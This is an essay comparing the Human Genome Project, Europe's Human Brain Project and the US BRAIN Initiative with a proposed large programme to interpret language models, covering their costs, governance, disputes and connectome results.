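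Opposition continued after the project began. Rechsteiner (1990) called it "mediocre science, terrible science policy" in *The human genome project*, a letter he circulated among biologists. He pointed out that $200 million would pay for 1,000 ordinary research grants each year, that about 95% of human DNA does not code for proteins, and that sequencing would train technicians rather than scientists. Utz, in *The Human Genome Project is simply a bad idea*, counts 55 people at 33 institutions who joined the campaign by writing to NIH. Rechsteiner also asked what anyone could do if the project's leaders announced after 15 years that they were only half finished. That was a fair question to ask of a megaproject, but it had a good answer in this case because anyone could measure progress by counting the bases sequenced.

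### Why sequencing suited a large budget

The committee described sequencing as "ideally an exercise of production, not of research". The basic method, which Frederick Sanger's group in Cambridge published in 1977, already worked and needed little judgement:

1. A technician copies a short piece of DNA many times, adding a small amount of a defective A that stops the copying wherever it goes in. The result is a mixture of fragments of different lengths, all ending at an A.
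2. The technician does the same with defective versions of C, G and T.
3. A gel sorts the fragments by length, finely enough to separate two that differ by a single base. Reading off the last base of each fragment, from the shortest to the longest, gives the sequence.

Each base in the sequence is either right or wrong, and two laboratories that sequence the same piece should get the same answer, so a manager could estimate the error rate by asking a second laboratory to repeat some of the work. The project's standard for finished sequence was 99.99% accuracy, which allows 300,000 errors in 3 billion bases. The National Human Genome Research Institute (NHGRI), which led NIH's share of the project, estimates that the final error rate was below one in 100,000, or fewer than 30,000 errors.

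The work was also easy to divide. A laboratory could sequence one chromosome, or part of one, without waiting for anyone else. *The Human Genome Project* (Collins, Morgan and Patrinos, 2003) reports that twenty centres in six countries took part and that the five largest held a weekly conference call. Its three authors led the project at NIH, the Wellcome Trust (a British charity) and the Department of Energy, so this is an insiders' account. In one exercise, two other centres checked a random selection of each centre's files. Managers tracked each centre's output through weekly reports and could reassign its unfinished sections. NIH also stopped funding centres that were too slow or too expensive.

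The cost per base fell steeply:

| Year | Cost per base | Kind of sequence | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1987 | $1 to $2 | Finished | National Research Council |
| 1999–2000 | About 10 cents | First draft | NHGRI |
| 2002 | About 9 cents | Finished | Collins and colleagues |
| 2003 | About 2 cents | Hypothetical second reference genome | NHGRI |
| 2006 | About half a cent | Draft | NHGRI |
| Late 2015 | Less than 0.00005 cents | Draft | NHGRI |

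The NHGRI rows are costs per genome divided by 3 billion. The sources do not all count the same expenses, which may explain part of the drop between 2002 and 2003. Between 1987 and 2002 the cost fell by a factor of 11 to 22, not far from the two successive fivefold improvements in the committee's plan. It fell much further after the project ended, from about $50 million per genome in 2003 to under $1,500 in late 2015, mostly because of new kinds of sequencing machine. Public money also supported some of the development of those machines, but computers were getting cheaper too, so the genome budget doesn't explain the whole fall.

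Most of the budget paid for something other than reading human DNA. NHGRI puts the American total at about $2.7 billion and the cost of producing the first human sequence, worldwide, at between $500 million and $1 billion. The rest went on maps, new technology, the genomes of other organisms, research on ethics, and management. (The Department of Energy's annual figures for 1988 to 2003 add up to $3.8 billion. At least part of the difference is inflation, because the $2.7 billion is usually given in 1991 dollars.)

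Large-scale sequencing began late. In April 1996 NIH started a pilot at six American centres, with $60 million over three years and a target of sequencing about 3% of human DNA in the first two. BioCentury's *National Center for Human Genome Research other research news* (1996) reported that NIH would scale up the pilot only if it succeeded. In February 1999, more than eight years after the project's official start, the centres had sequenced less than 15% of the genome. By then they had the automation and software they needed, but an impatient funder could easily have taken the low percentage for failure.

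### The Bermuda rules and the race with Celera

Scientists normally keep their data to themselves until they publish. The American agencies had required genome researchers to release theirs within six months. At a meeting convened by the Wellcome Trust in Bermuda in 1996, the project's leading scientists agreed that any assembled stretch of more than about 1,000 to 2,000 bases would go into a public database within 24 hours.

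Two years later the biologist Craig Venter and a maker of sequencing machines founded Celera Genomics to sequence the human genome for profit. Celera skipped the mapping stage. It broke the whole genome into random pieces, sequenced them, and used computers to fit the overlapping pieces together. The public project's leaders worried that researchers might have to pay for a subscription to read the human genome.

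In response, Francis Collins proposed bringing the public draft forward by 18 months, to the spring of 2000. The centres would have to increase their output about tenfold in a few months, although earlier attempts to more than double or triple it in a year had nearly always failed. The new machines performed badly at first, but by January 2000 the centres together were sequencing 1,000 bases a second, about as many as a very well-equipped laboratory had sequenced in a day in the mid-1980s. Celera and the public project announced their drafts together on 26 June 2000.

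Competition probably sped up the public project, but only because the slow work on methods had come first. Celera's work does not show that a company could have done the whole job more cheaply by itself, because the company also used the public data, which the Bermuda rules made freely available every day.

The race also gave economists an unusual chance to measure how restrictions on data affect later research and products. Heidi Williams (2013), in *Intellectual Property Rights and Innovation*, studied genes that Celera sequenced before the public project did. Celera controlled the use of those sequences for up to two years, until the public centres sequenced the same genes again and anyone could use them. Williams compared these genes with genes that had been public all along, and found that Celera's restrictions reduced both later research and the development of products such as diagnostic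 tests by about 20 to 30%. The effect lasted after the restrictions ended.

Williams tried to rule out the possibility that Celera's genes were less interesting by comparing genes sequenced in the same year and by following individual genes as they became public. Both comparisons supported her original finding. In later work with Bhaven Sampat, however, she found that patents on human genes had little effect on subsequent research. The loss may therefore have come from Celera's particular terms, and her Celera study does not show that all intellectual property is as harmful.

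A funder could easily require interpretability researchers to publish all their findings about an open model within a day. It would be much harder to get the same promise about a leading commercial model from a company like Anthropic, which intends to use interpretability for commercial advantage.

### What the sequence left open

The committee warned in 1988 that the complete sequence "will not by itself explain human biology". It was right, as the number of genes illustrates. The committee expected about 100,000. Shortly before the project ended, a government web page, *Human Genome Research*, gave "more than 30,000", and the U.S. Department of Energy's *Human Genome Project* now gives 20,000 to 25,000. A roundworm with about a thousand cells has roughly 20,000, so the number of genes explains very little of the difference between a worm and a person. The committee also thought existing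 software could find virtually all the genes in a sequence, but biologists were still revising the count long after 2003.

The dispute over ENCODE was more fundamental. The ENCODE (Encyclopedia of DNA Elements) consortium began cataloguing the genome's working parts in 2003. In 2012 its members announced that they had assigned biochemical functions to 80% of the genome. They counted a stretch of DNA as functional if it took part in at least one measurable event in at least one type of cell, such as being copied into RNA or binding to a protein.

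Dan Graur and other evolutionary biologists objected that a cell does many things with its DNA that make no difference to the organism. In their view, a stretch of DNA has a function only if natural selection has preserved it for what it does. Most estimates based on that test put the functional share at around a tenth of the genome. Sean Eddy, a computational biologist, proposed putting random DNA into a cell as a control, to see how much of it would pass ENCODE's tests. Members of the consortium later accepted that which parts count as functional depends on whether the evidence is biochemical, evolutionary or genetic.

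Both sides in this argument had the same sequence of 3 billion letters and broadly accepted the same measurements. They disagreed about what it means for part of the genome to have a function, and more sequencing could not settle that.

Researchers can understand clearly what one part of a system does and still need decades to control it in practice. Rechsteiner complained in 1990 that biologists knew the sequence and structure of RAS, a protein involved in many cancers, but had no treatment based on that knowledge. In 2021, US regulators approved the first drug that blocks a RAS protein directly.

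The 2003 sequence was also incomplete. It covered just over 90% of the genome, as much as the technology of the time allowed, according to Genetic Literacy Project's *The Human Genome Project* (2024). Most of the missing DNA was highly repetitive, so a short reading from it could belong in many places. In 2022 another consortium used machines that read many thousands of bases at a time to publish the first gapless sequence of a human genome, apart from the Y chromosome. The project's leaders could still declare success in 2003 because they had set a realistic target of 95% of the gene-containing part at 99.99% accuracy, and they reached about 98%.

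This doesn't mean the critics of 1990 were right about the project as a whole. Janet Stavnezer, who had written to NIH that most of the genome was junk as far as anyone could tell, later told Utz that the effort had been "a most important and wonderful project". The project gave every biologist a reference that most now use without thinking about it.

### Reading a network and understanding it

Interpretability researchers already have the equivalent of the genome sequence: a model's weights, complete and without significant copying errors. In *Mapping the Mind of a Neural Net*, an interview by the venture capital firm Sequoia Capital, Goodfire's chief executive Eric Ho welcomes the comparison with the genome project. He also considers researchers' "perfect access" to a network's neurons and weights a huge advantage.

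Having a network's weights already available is an advantage, but it weakens the comparison, because the genome project spent its money on sequencing DNA. Interpretability therefore starts about where biology was in 2003, when the sequence was complete but researchers still disagreed about what its parts did. The 1988 committee deliberately left working that out, which it called "the crucial task of functional studies", to ordinary research grants. The project's success is good evidence that a large programme can sequence a genome, but much weaker evidence that one can work out what a genome does.

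At this second stage, however, networks are much easier to experiment on than cells. A researcher can switch off any neuron on any input, see what changes and restore it, usually within seconds. Biologists need days or weeks to do something similar to a stretch of DNA in a dish, and for ethical reasons they mostly can't do it in people. An argument like the one over ENCODE might be settled much faster if both sides could run every experiment they thought of.

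Supporters of a large programme can also reply that the genome project was useful because it produced a shared catalogue, and that a catalogue of a network's neurons or features could be useful in the same way. Critics in 1988 objected that biologists would not know for decades what most of the genes did. The committee answered that the sequence would be a useful "dictionary" anyway. A scientist who discovered a protein in yeast, for example, could look up similar human genes and start experiments on them. Ho also proposes measuring progress by rebuilding a network's activity from the concepts found so far and calculating what percentage of the activity they explain, with the aim of steadily raising that percentage.

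This is a reasonable goal, but it would work like the genome project only under certain conditions:

- Two laboratories cataloguing the same model should end up with nearly the same entries. Neurons do well here, because the model's design fixes how many there are. The features that a sparse autoencoder finds depend on its settings.
- Researchers must be able to count mistakes. Tigges and colleagues' figure of 73% is a start, but it scores a large set of descriptions together, and a description can be half right in a way that a base cannot. Eddy's control applies as well: if the same procedure finds convincing meanings in a network with random weights, then its results for a trained network prove little.
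- The entries must stay useful. Any two people differ at roughly 3 million of their 3 billion bases, so one reference genome serves everybody, and Collins and colleagues list its useful life as "perpetual". Companies replace their models every few months, and each new model has new weights. Either much of the old catalogue has to carry over or researchers must be able to make a new one quickly and cheaply.
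- The catalogue must help someone before anyone understands how its entries work together, as the genome did for people hunting disease genes. For a network this might mean finding the neurons involved in deception without knowing the whole process that leads to it.

Whether such a catalogue needs a megaproject depends on how much money or labour each entry takes. If a model had ten million neurons and an adequate description of each cost ten cents (both figures are invented), the catalogue would cost $1 million, which a large company or a modest foundation could pay. But if a trustworthy description took a researcher a full day, about as long as Gao and colleagues spent on each of their small circuits, the same catalogue would take about 40,000 person-years. That is close to the 30,000 person-years that the genome would have needed in 1988, when the committee advised the government to fund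 better methods first.

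## Europe's Human Brain Project

The Human Brain Project was a European programme that ran from October 2013 to September 2023 and aimed to understand the human brain by modelling it in a computer. Neuroscientists had no measure of its progress comparable to the genome project's count of bases, which anyone could follow. Within a year of the launch, hundreds of neuroscientists were threatening to boycott the project.

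### A billion euros for a simulated brain

The idea came from Henry Markram, a neuroscientist at EPFL, the Swiss Federal Institute of Technology in Lausanne. In 2005 he founded the Blue Brain Project, which used an IBM supercomputer to simulate a small part of a rat's brain. In a 2009 talk he proposed simulating all of the human brain's 86 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses, the junctions where neurons pass signals to each other. "We can do it within 10 years," he told the audience, according to Scientific American's *Why the Human Brain Project Went Wrong*. He suggested that the model might speed up drug discovery, replace some animal experiments and perhaps even be conscious.

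The European Commission had opened a competition for "flagship" projects of about €1 billion each, which it hoped would help European industry catch up with the United States. In January 2013, a jury of 25 experts chose two of the six finalists, the Human Brain Project and a programme to find uses for graphene, a very thin form of carbon. The Commission kept the jurors' names secret. At least one was a neuroscientist, but the rest came from other fields.

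The billion was never a firm commitment. Frégnac and Laurent (2014) pointed out in *Where is the brain in the Human Brain Project?* that the Commission expected to pay a little under half, and scientists would have to raise the rest from national governments and other funders. The project eventually received €607 million, including €406 million from the EU, according to Scientific American's *Scientists Tried to Re-create an Entire Human Brain in a Computer*, first published in Nature. The total is about a fifteenth of ten billion dollars.

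The project's stated aim also varied. In public, Markram promised a simulated human brain, while the grant proposal promised computing infrastructure for brain researchers, which would help "ultimately to emulate the computational capabilities of the brain". *Human Brain Project 10 Years Assessment* (Pipa, Chiappalone and colleagues, 2024), an evaluation for the Commission, quotes this wording. Someone who expected a simulated brain could easily reach the opposite verdict on the results from someone who expected a computing service.

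### Rebuilding a piece of rat cortex

The fullest account of Markram's method, *Reconstruction and Simulation of Neocortical Microcircuitry* by Markram, Muller and colleagues, came out in October 2015, nearly three years after the award. It described a simulation of 0.29 cubic millimetres of rat neocortex, the layered outer part of the brain. EPFL's *A major proof of concept for brain simulation* (2015) calls Blue Brain the "simulation core" of the Human Brain Project. However, Markram and his students had been collecting data on the rat cortex since the 1990s, so the result can't be credited entirely to the European money.

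Nobody could measure every neuron and synapse in the tissue. The researchers measured a sample and used rules to infer the rest:

1. They recorded from more than 14,000 neurons in slices of cortex from two-week-old rats and stained them to show their shapes. Only 2,052 came out clearly enough to classify, and the researchers could rebuild 1,009 of those in three dimensions. They distinguished 55 types and made slightly varied copies of the rebuilt neurons.
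2. They measured the thickness of the cortex's layers and counted the cells, then filled a virtual block with about 31,000 neurons in matching proportions.
3. A neuron sends signals along its axon and receives them mainly on branches called dendrites. Software found about 640 million places where an axon passed close enough to another neuron's dendrite to form a synapse. It removed most of these, using rules drawn from the number and spacing of synapses in real tissue, and kept about 37 million.
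4. They injected current into more than 3,900 real neurons, recorded the responses, and adjusted the model neurons until they responded in similar ways.
5. They set the strength of each kind of connection. For the vast majority of kinds nobody had measured it, so they used averages from broader groups.
6. They ran the model on a supercomputer and compared its activity with experiments that they had not used to build it.

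The fourth step used a standard equation for the voltage *V* across a patch of a neuron's membrane:

*C* d*V*/d*t* = *I* − Σ *gₖ*(*V* − *Eₖ*)

Here *I* is the incoming current and *C* is the membrane's capacity to store charge. Each *k* is one kind of ion channel, a pore that lets charged particles through. *gₖ* is how easily current flows through those channels at that moment, and *Eₖ* is the voltage at which the flow stops. The researchers included up to 13 kinds of channel and used software to search for the best-matching density of each. A neuron in a language model is far simpler than these simulated neurons.

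The most convincing result was that the simulation matched the effect of calcium on real brain slices. At the calcium level laboratories normally use for slices, the simulated neurons fired together in slow bursts, about once a second, as neurons in real slices do. At lower levels, closer to those in a living brain, the simulated neurons fired irregularly instead. The researchers then lowered the calcium in real slices and saw the same change. The model also responded to a simulated touch on a whisker much as living rats do, although too few of its neurons went quiet. Most responses came within 10 to 20 milliseconds, and inhibitory neurons, which suppress the activity of others, generally responded first.

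Markram and colleagues emphasise that they did not adjust the model to match the experiments on living animals, which is impressive, but they did choose the calcium level at which to run it. They set it close to the point where bursts turn into irregular firing, and the effects they examined appear only there. They had also strengthened the synapses earlier, because the simulated signals were weaker than real ones. They concluded that published measurements of synaptic strength were about three times too low for excitatory connections and two times too low for inhibitory ones. They may well have been right, since other studies suggested the same, but a model with this many inferred values leaves a lot of room for such corrections.

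The simulation did not reproduce the way a living cortex can alternate between active and quiet periods. It left out blood vessels, glia (the brain's other main type of cell) and plasticity, the changes in synapses through which animals learn. Only about a fifth of the synapses in this piece of tissue come from neurons inside it. The model included some input from the thalamus, which relays signals from the senses, but very little of the other input from outside the tissue.

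The simulated piece of rat brain was also tiny. It had 31,000 neurons, which NeuroBanter's *A first draft of a digital brain* (2015) called "pretty modest by today's standards", and a human brain has nearly three million times as many. According to Popular Science's *This Simulated Rat Brain Is Amazing, But Won’t Solve Brain’s Mysteries*, simulating the piece took a billion calculations every 25 microseconds, and Markram estimated that a human brain would need a billion times more. That comes to 4 × 10²² calculations per second, roughly 750 times what the $2.4 billion of chips in the illustrative interpretability budget could do.

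### The revolt of 2014

In June 2014 Markram and the two other members of the project's executive committee submitted a plan for its next phase. The plan cut the subproject on cognitive neuroscience, the study of how the brain produces abilities such as memory and perception, and 18 laboratories lost their place.

The response was the *Open message to the European Commission concerning the Human Brain Project* (2014), dated 7 July, which more than 800 scientists eventually signed. The signatories supported a large public investment in brain research but thought this project was "not on course". Many laboratories had refused to join from the start because they considered its approach too narrow, and it was now becoming narrower. The signatories also criticised the project's governance and lack of openness. They asked the Commission to review the science and management carefully before renewing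 the funding, and to move the money to grants for individual researchers if the review could not fix the problems. Otherwise they would not apply for partnering projects. This threat was serious because those projects were supposed to bring in about half of the budget.

Yves Frégnac and Gilles Laurent, two neuroscientists who had originally supported the project, argued in Nature in September that neuroscience was not ready for a simulation of the brain. The letter, which Laurent had also signed, barely addressed this question. They wrote that researchers lacked a detailed connectome (a map of the connections between neurons), a common data format and, most importantly, biological hypotheses for the simulations to test. Supporters often pointed out that biologists had attacked the genome project too. Frégnac and Laurent answered that the genome project, unlike the Human Brain Project, had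 well-defined goals and mostly technological problems.

Other critics said that even a perfect copy would explain little about memory or emotion, just as copying a computer's hardware atom by atom would reveal little about its software. The 2015 paper suggests a partial answer. In the model, Markram and colleagues could switch off one layer or one type of neuron at a time. They found that blocking the upper layers pushed the network towards synchronised bursts, while blocking the deeper layers did the opposite. Biologists would find it very hard to do such a complete set of experiments on real tissue. A copy that researchers can experiment on freely is therefore more useful than the critics allowed, though researchers still have to decide which experiments are worth doing.

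### Mediation and a new direction

The project's board of directors agreed to mediation in September 2014. The mediation committee had 27 members from inside and outside the project, and all but two of them agreed with the critics on almost every point. The committee found, in a report published in March 2015, that Markram and two other scientists controlled the board, and through it the distribution of money among 112 institutions. Markram and several other board members had benefited from their own funding decisions. Markram also reported to the advisory boards and was a member of all of them.

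The mediators wanted the project to have fewer scientific priorities and a set of concrete objectives that it could achieve in the time available. They asked it to restore cognitive neuroscience and to hold open competitions that would bring in outside researchers. They also thought the project had damaged its credibility by raising unrealistic expectations. Bio-IT World's *Systematic Overhaul Recommended for Human Brain Project* (2015) reports that they wanted the directors to break the planned simulation into smaller parts.

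The board had voted on 26 February to abolish the three-person executive committee, and a board of 22 took over. Cognitive neuroscience returned to the project, and every group, including Markram's, would have to reapply for funding every two years. Senior management changed several more times between 2016 and 2020.

The project gradually became a provider of tools. In 2016 it opened six computing platforms, for purposes such as brain simulation and robotics, which at first worked largely separately. It later combined them into EBRAINS, an online service that gives researchers data, brain atlases, simulation software and access to supercomputers. In March 2023 the Commission rejected a €38 million application to keep EBRAINS running. It then reopened the competition and in January 2024 awarded the €38 million, which was to last until 2026.

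### What the money produced

Nobody simulated a human brain, but the project's scientists did a lot of useful work. Their atlas maps about 200 brain regions using thin slices of donated brains, and accounts for differences between people. It helped researchers identify six previously unknown regions in the prefrontal cortex. Other groups in the project built computers that imitate how neurons signal, and worked on implants to restore some sight to blind people.

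The most promising medical work may be on epilepsy. Surgeons can sometimes stop seizures by removing the tissue where the seizures start, but first they have to find it. Viktor Jirsa's group in Marseille combines scans of a patient's brain with a mathematical model of brain activity to estimate where that patient's seizures start. A trial called EPINOV, which began in 2019, recruited 356 people in 11 French hospitals to test whether this improves surgery. Pipa and colleagues were still waiting for the results in 2024. Jirsa says he couldn't have done the work without EBRAINS.

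An independent panel, Pipa and colleagues, concluded that the project had transformed several areas of brain research. They counted more than 3,000 publications, 92 patent applications and 12 new companies. The project exceeded nine of its 15 performance targets, particularly those for how many institutions used EBRAINS or contributed to it. These are reasonable measures of a computing service, but they don't measure progress in understanding the brain. The panel acknowledged that nobody fully understands the brain yet, and that linking its smallest parts to behaviour is still at an early stage.

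Several neuroscientists were more critical in 2023. Frégnac, by then a member of the project, said, "I don't see the brain; I see bits of the brain." Fred Wolf, who had left the project after signing the open letter, would have expected ten years of work to produce a conceptual breakthrough but did not see one. John Ngai, director of the US BRAIN Initiative, which began in the same year as the Human Brain Project, thought it was defensible to focus on gathering data when the steps towards a major goal are uncertain.

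### Poor management or an undefined goal?

The evidence of poor management is strong. The mediators documented conflicts of interest that funders would not normally allow even in a small grant, and the decision to drop cognitive neuroscience directly set off the revolt. Scientific American puts much of the blame on the Commission, which failed to require ordinary checks when it set up the project. The graphene flagship won the same competition and had a similar budget, but it shared control among many groups and caused little controversy.

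The graphene programme also had a much clearer task than the Human Brain Project. Its researchers were trying to commercialise a known material and did not first have to work out what success would mean. Graphene's smoother progress therefore fits either explanation.

The period after 2015 is more informative. If bad management had been the main obstacle, the new board, the open competitions and the return of cognitive neuroscience should have brought the project closer to explaining the brain. These changes seem to have helped with the tools and the medical work. But eight years later, researchers still complained that the results were fragmented. David Hansel, a neuroscientist in Paris who had signed the letter, said the project never had a list of reasonable questions to answer: "Basically, the 'goal' was to understand the brain." This isn't a clean test either, since the project had less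 money than expected and had lost a lot of goodwill.

On balance, poor management best explains why the project fell apart so quickly, and the undefined goal best explains why better management did not produce an account of the brain. The two problems also made each other worse. If the project had agreed on a test for a successful simulation, its leaders would have found it harder to drop a whole field without showing what the project would lose, and critics could have argued from results instead of organising a boycott.

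### A programme to explain a whole language model

Interpretability researchers already have what Markram wanted to build. A copy of a language model's weights reproduces the model's behaviour, and nobody has to infer 37 million synapses from a sample. Yet the weights alone explain very little. If the Human Brain Project had simulated a whole brain perfectly, neuroscientists would likewise have had a brain that was easy to experiment on, but they would still have had to do most of the explaining.

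A programme that set out to "understand" a leading language model could therefore repeat the Human Brain Project's mistake, even with perfect data and honest managers. Eric Ho's proposal to track the percentage of a network's activity that can be reconstructed from known concepts runs this risk. Markram and colleagues also judged their model mainly by whether it reproduced activity. An interpretability programme could reconstruct 99% of a network's activity and still be unable to predict when the network will deceive someone.

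Work on small circuits suggests a better test. Gao and colleagues' account of how a model closes nested lists predicted that long lists would cause a particular error, and they did. A funder could test larger explanations in the same way, by having outsiders choose behaviours in advance and checking whether the explanations predict when the model will fail. If the goal were to detect faults reliably, the funder would specify the faults and the acceptable error rates before paying for the tools. Neuroscientists in 2013 could not easily have set such tests for a simulated human brain because they had no whole brain to run them on, whereas each test on a language model might take an afternoon.

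Without tests like these, a large programme would probably shift towards what it could deliver, as the Human Brain Project did with EBRAINS. Shared software, open models and catalogues of neurons would help many researchers, and the illustrative budget includes $1.5 billion for such tools. A funder who mainly wants these can buy them for far less than $10 billion, without promising a full explanation.

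## The BRAIN Initiative and connectome mapping

The United States announced the BRAIN Initiative (Brain Research through Advancing Innovative Neurotechnologies) in April 2013, a few months after the Human Brain Project won its funding. The initiative is still running and has spread its money over many separate grants, largely for instruments and data. It never promised to simulate a brain. Neuroscientists have also mapped the connections in several nervous systems, so we can now check how much such a map explains.

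### From an activity map to a set of tools

The programme grew out of a 2012 proposal for a single product, the Brain Activity Map. Six scientists, including the geneticist George Church, called for a public project like the Human Genome Project that would record the activity of every neuron in a large connected group. Harvard Magazine's *Brain Mapping project to rival or surpass human genome project* reports that they suggested starting with the fruit fly's medulla, which has 15,000 neurons, and working up to several million neurons in a mammal.

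The government put up $110 million for the first year: $50 million from DARPA, $40 million from NIH and $20 million from the National Science Foundation. Private foundations pledged another $122 million a year. Nobody had yet settled what the programme would do, and NIH asked 15 scientists to decide. One of them, Joshua Sanes of Harvard, said they would consider the activity map but keep an open mind. He expected the programme to pursue "goals neuroscientists already agree are very valuable", meaning tools for studying brain activity in more detail.

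The group worked for 14 months. Its own account, *The BRAIN Initiative*, describes four expert workshops, each with time for public comment. In September 2013, well before the full plan was ready, the group recommended priorities for the first grants. NIH used these priorities to invite proposals for tools that would show the brain in action, and awarded $46 million. This was a sensible start because neuroscientists with opposing theories could agree that they wanted to record more neurons.

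Bader, Bingham and colleagues (2025), in *The NIH BRAIN Initiative’s Impacts in Systems and Computational Neuroscience*, list the seven priorities of the final plan. In plainer words, they are:

1. Identify the brain's types of cell.
2. Map its connections, from single synapses up to the whole brain.
3. Record its activity.
4. Show what causes what, by switching neurons on and off.
5. Find general principles, using theory and data analysis.
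6. Study the human brain.
7. Combine all of this to explain how brain activity produces thought and behaviour.

The plan did not depend on any one method succeeding, so NIH could stop funding a weak one without admitting that the whole programme had failed. Markram's project could not easily have done the same. But nobody could say what result would show that the BRAIN Initiative had finished its work.

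Some parts of the BRAIN Initiative did resemble the genome project. *The NIH BRAIN Initiative* (Mott, Gordon and Koroshetz, 2018) describes a $250 million census of brain cells as the initiative's largest project. Researchers measured which genes were active in millions of individual cells and sorted the cells into types. By the end of 2023 they had an atlas of the whole mouse brain with about 5,300 cell types.

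The programme also helped scale up calcium imaging. Researchers alter an animal's neurons to make a protein that glows when calcium enters the cell, which happens when the neuron fires. They then film the brain through a microscope. Some groups have recorded about a million neurons at once. Other grants supported sensors for the chemicals that neurons release, and ways to target one type of cell without affecting its neighbours.

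These tools clearly changed what neuroscientists can do in a laboratory, but their contribution to understanding is harder to measure. Bader and colleagues, all NIH staff, reviewed the programme's first ten years in *The NIH BRAIN Initiative’s Impacts in Systems and Computational Neuroscience, 2014-2023*, relying heavily on publications and citations. Outside referees, whose comments appear with the paper, called the evidence of impact incomplete because it had no comparison group. Bader's team then added ordinary NIH grants from the same period. This makes the assessment fairer, but citation counts still don't show whether neuroscientists are closer to explaining memory.

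### A budget that halved in two years

NIH's part of the programme peaked at $680 million in 2023 and fell to $321 million by 2025. Congress funds it through the regular budgets of ten NIH institutes and through the 21st Century Cures Act, a 2016 law that set a different amount in advance for each year from 2017 to 2026.

| Fiscal year | Regular budgets | Cures Act | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | $468 million | $152 million | $620 million |
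| 2023 | $230 million | $450 million | $680 million |
| 2024 | $230 million | $172 million | $402 million |
| 2025 | $230 million | $91 million | $321 million |
| 2026 | $234 million | $195 million | $429 million |

The figures up to 2025 come from the NIH BRAIN Initiative's *Understanding the BRAIN Initiative Budget*, and those for 2026 from The Transmitter's *Neuroscience, BRAIN Initiative gain budget in ‘bad’ NIH funding bill*. When the Cures Act payment tripled in 2023, Congress cut the regular budgets by half. The payment then fell as scheduled, but Congress did not restore the regular budgets, and the programme's funding fell by 40% in a year.

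The last Cures Act payment was for 2026. The Transmitter's *Letter asks Congress for nearly $500 million to sustain BRAIN Initiative* reports that 150 organisations asked for $468 million for 2027 to make up for the loss. The end date had been public for ten years, but the programme still had no agreed replacement for the money.

Funding over the five years in the table totals about $2.5 billion, a quarter of the illustrative interpretability budget, and most of it is still awarded in modest amounts. A call for proposals in August 2026 offered teams of three to six investigators around $1 million a year. They had 38 days to apply, a deadline that a former grant holder called "crazy" in The Transmitter's *Incredible shrinking grant deadlines at the BRAIN Initiative* (2026).

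### What a wiring diagram predicts

To make a connectome, researchers cut brain tissue into extremely thin slices, photograph each slice with an electron microscope, and follow every branch of every neuron from one slice to the next. The first complete connectome was that of *Caenorhabditis elegans*, a worm about a millimetre long. John White, Sydney Brenner and their colleagues in Cambridge mapped its 302 neurons and about 5,000 chemical synapses by hand and published the result in 1986.

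Researchers have used the worm's map to make some good predictions. In 2017 Gang Yan and colleagues treated the nervous system as a control problem and calculated which neurons the worm needs to control its muscles. These included PDB, a neuron whose function nobody knew. When they destroyed it with a laser, the worm's large body bends changed, which is consistent with a role in movement. They also predicted which members of one class of motor neuron would matter individually, and experiments supported that prediction.

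The map is much worse at predicting activity, and 37 years after it was published neuroscientists were still working out how signals travel through the worm's 302 neurons. In 2023 Francesco Randi and colleagues at Princeton activated the worm's neurons one at a time with light and recorded how the others responded, covering more than 23,000 pairs. The signals did not spread as anatomy-based models predicted. One reason is that neurons also release molecules that drift to cells they have no synapse with, and wiring diagrams don't show these connections.

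Mapping the adult fruit fly's brain was a far bigger job. *Neuronal wiring diagram of an adult brain*, published in October 2024, gives a round figure of 100 million synapses. The brain has 139,255 neurons, and *Network Statistics of the Whole-Brain Connectome of Drosophila* reports about 2.7 million connections between them, leaving out the weakest. Software did the first tracing, and a large community of scientists and volunteers corrected it.

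Philip Shiu and colleagues used this map to build a simple model of the fly's whole brain. Each model neuron adds up its incoming signals and fires when the total passes a threshold. The researchers knew how the neurons connected and could predict which chemical each one released, but they gave them all the same electrical properties. When they activated the sugar-sensing neurons, the model correctly identified neurons that respond to taste and that flies need to start feeding. It also predicted which neurons would trigger feeding movements, and the researchers confirmed this by activating those neurons in live flies.

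The clearest success in predicting activity came from a smaller circuit. In *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system* (2024), Janne Lappalainen and colleagues modelled 64 types of cell in the part of the fly's visual system that detects motion. A simplified version of their equation for the voltage *Vᵢ* of neuron *i* is

*τᵢ* d*Vᵢ*/d*t* = −*Vᵢ* + *rᵢ* + *eᵢ* + Σ *sᵢⱼ* *nᵢⱼ* *f*(*Vⱼ*)

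Here *nᵢⱼ* is the number of synapses from neuron *j* to neuron *i*, which researchers can count on the map, and *eᵢ* is any input from the eye. The function *f* sets how much signal a neuron sends at a given voltage. The map doesn't give a neuron's speed of response *τᵢ*, its resting level *rᵢ* or the strength *sᵢⱼ* of a single synapse. The researchers found these values by training the model to detect motion in videos, much as developers train any neural network. Although they did not show it recordings of real neurons, the model's activity agreed with measurements from 26 earlier studies, including which cells respond to movement in which direction.

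This is strong evidence that a connectome can be useful, but the researchers also had to know what the circuit was for, which decades of work on fly vision had already established. For most of the fly brain's 139,255 neurons, nobody could specify a task to train a model on. The result also did not depend on mapping the whole brain, because the researchers used partial maps of the visual system.

It is also unclear how well one fly's map applies to another. *A consensus cell type atlas from multiple connectomes* compares the new map with an earlier one covering part of another fly's brain. Strong connections were mostly the same in both, but the exact strengths varied more than expected, and one fly had almost twice as many cells of the most common type in a region involved in memory. As a rule of thumb, the researchers suggest trusting a connection if it has more than ten synapses or supplies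 more than 1% of the receiving cell's input.

### A cubic millimetre of mouse

Mammal brains are much harder to map. In 2016 IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services, committed $100 million to Machine Intelligence from Cortical Networks (MICrONS). Its teams were to map the neurons in one cubic millimetre of a rodent's cortex, record the same neurons while the animal used its eyes, and use the results to improve machine learning. Scientific American's *The U.S. Government Launches a $100-Million "Apollo Project of the Brain"* describes three competing teams. Two planned to use microscopes, and the third wanted to label each neuron with its own DNA barcode, a method that had never worked.

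In April 2025, a team from Baylor College of Medicine, the Allen Institute and Princeton published a map of part of a mouse's visual cortex. *Functional connectomics spanning multiple areas of mouse visual cortex* (Bae, Baptiste and colleagues, 2025) presents the main dataset. The researchers recorded more than 70,000 neurons over 14 sessions while showing the mouse videos, then sliced the same tissue and found about 500 million synapses in it. Software traced most of the neurons' branches, and people have checked only a small part of its work.

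Ding, Fahey and colleagues (2025), in *Functional connectomics reveals general wiring rule in mouse visual cortex*, used the data to show that neurons that respond to similar things are more likely to connect, even across layers or areas. Proximity alone does not explain the effect. Earlier work had found this rule in small samples from one area, and the larger map showed that it holds fairly generally.

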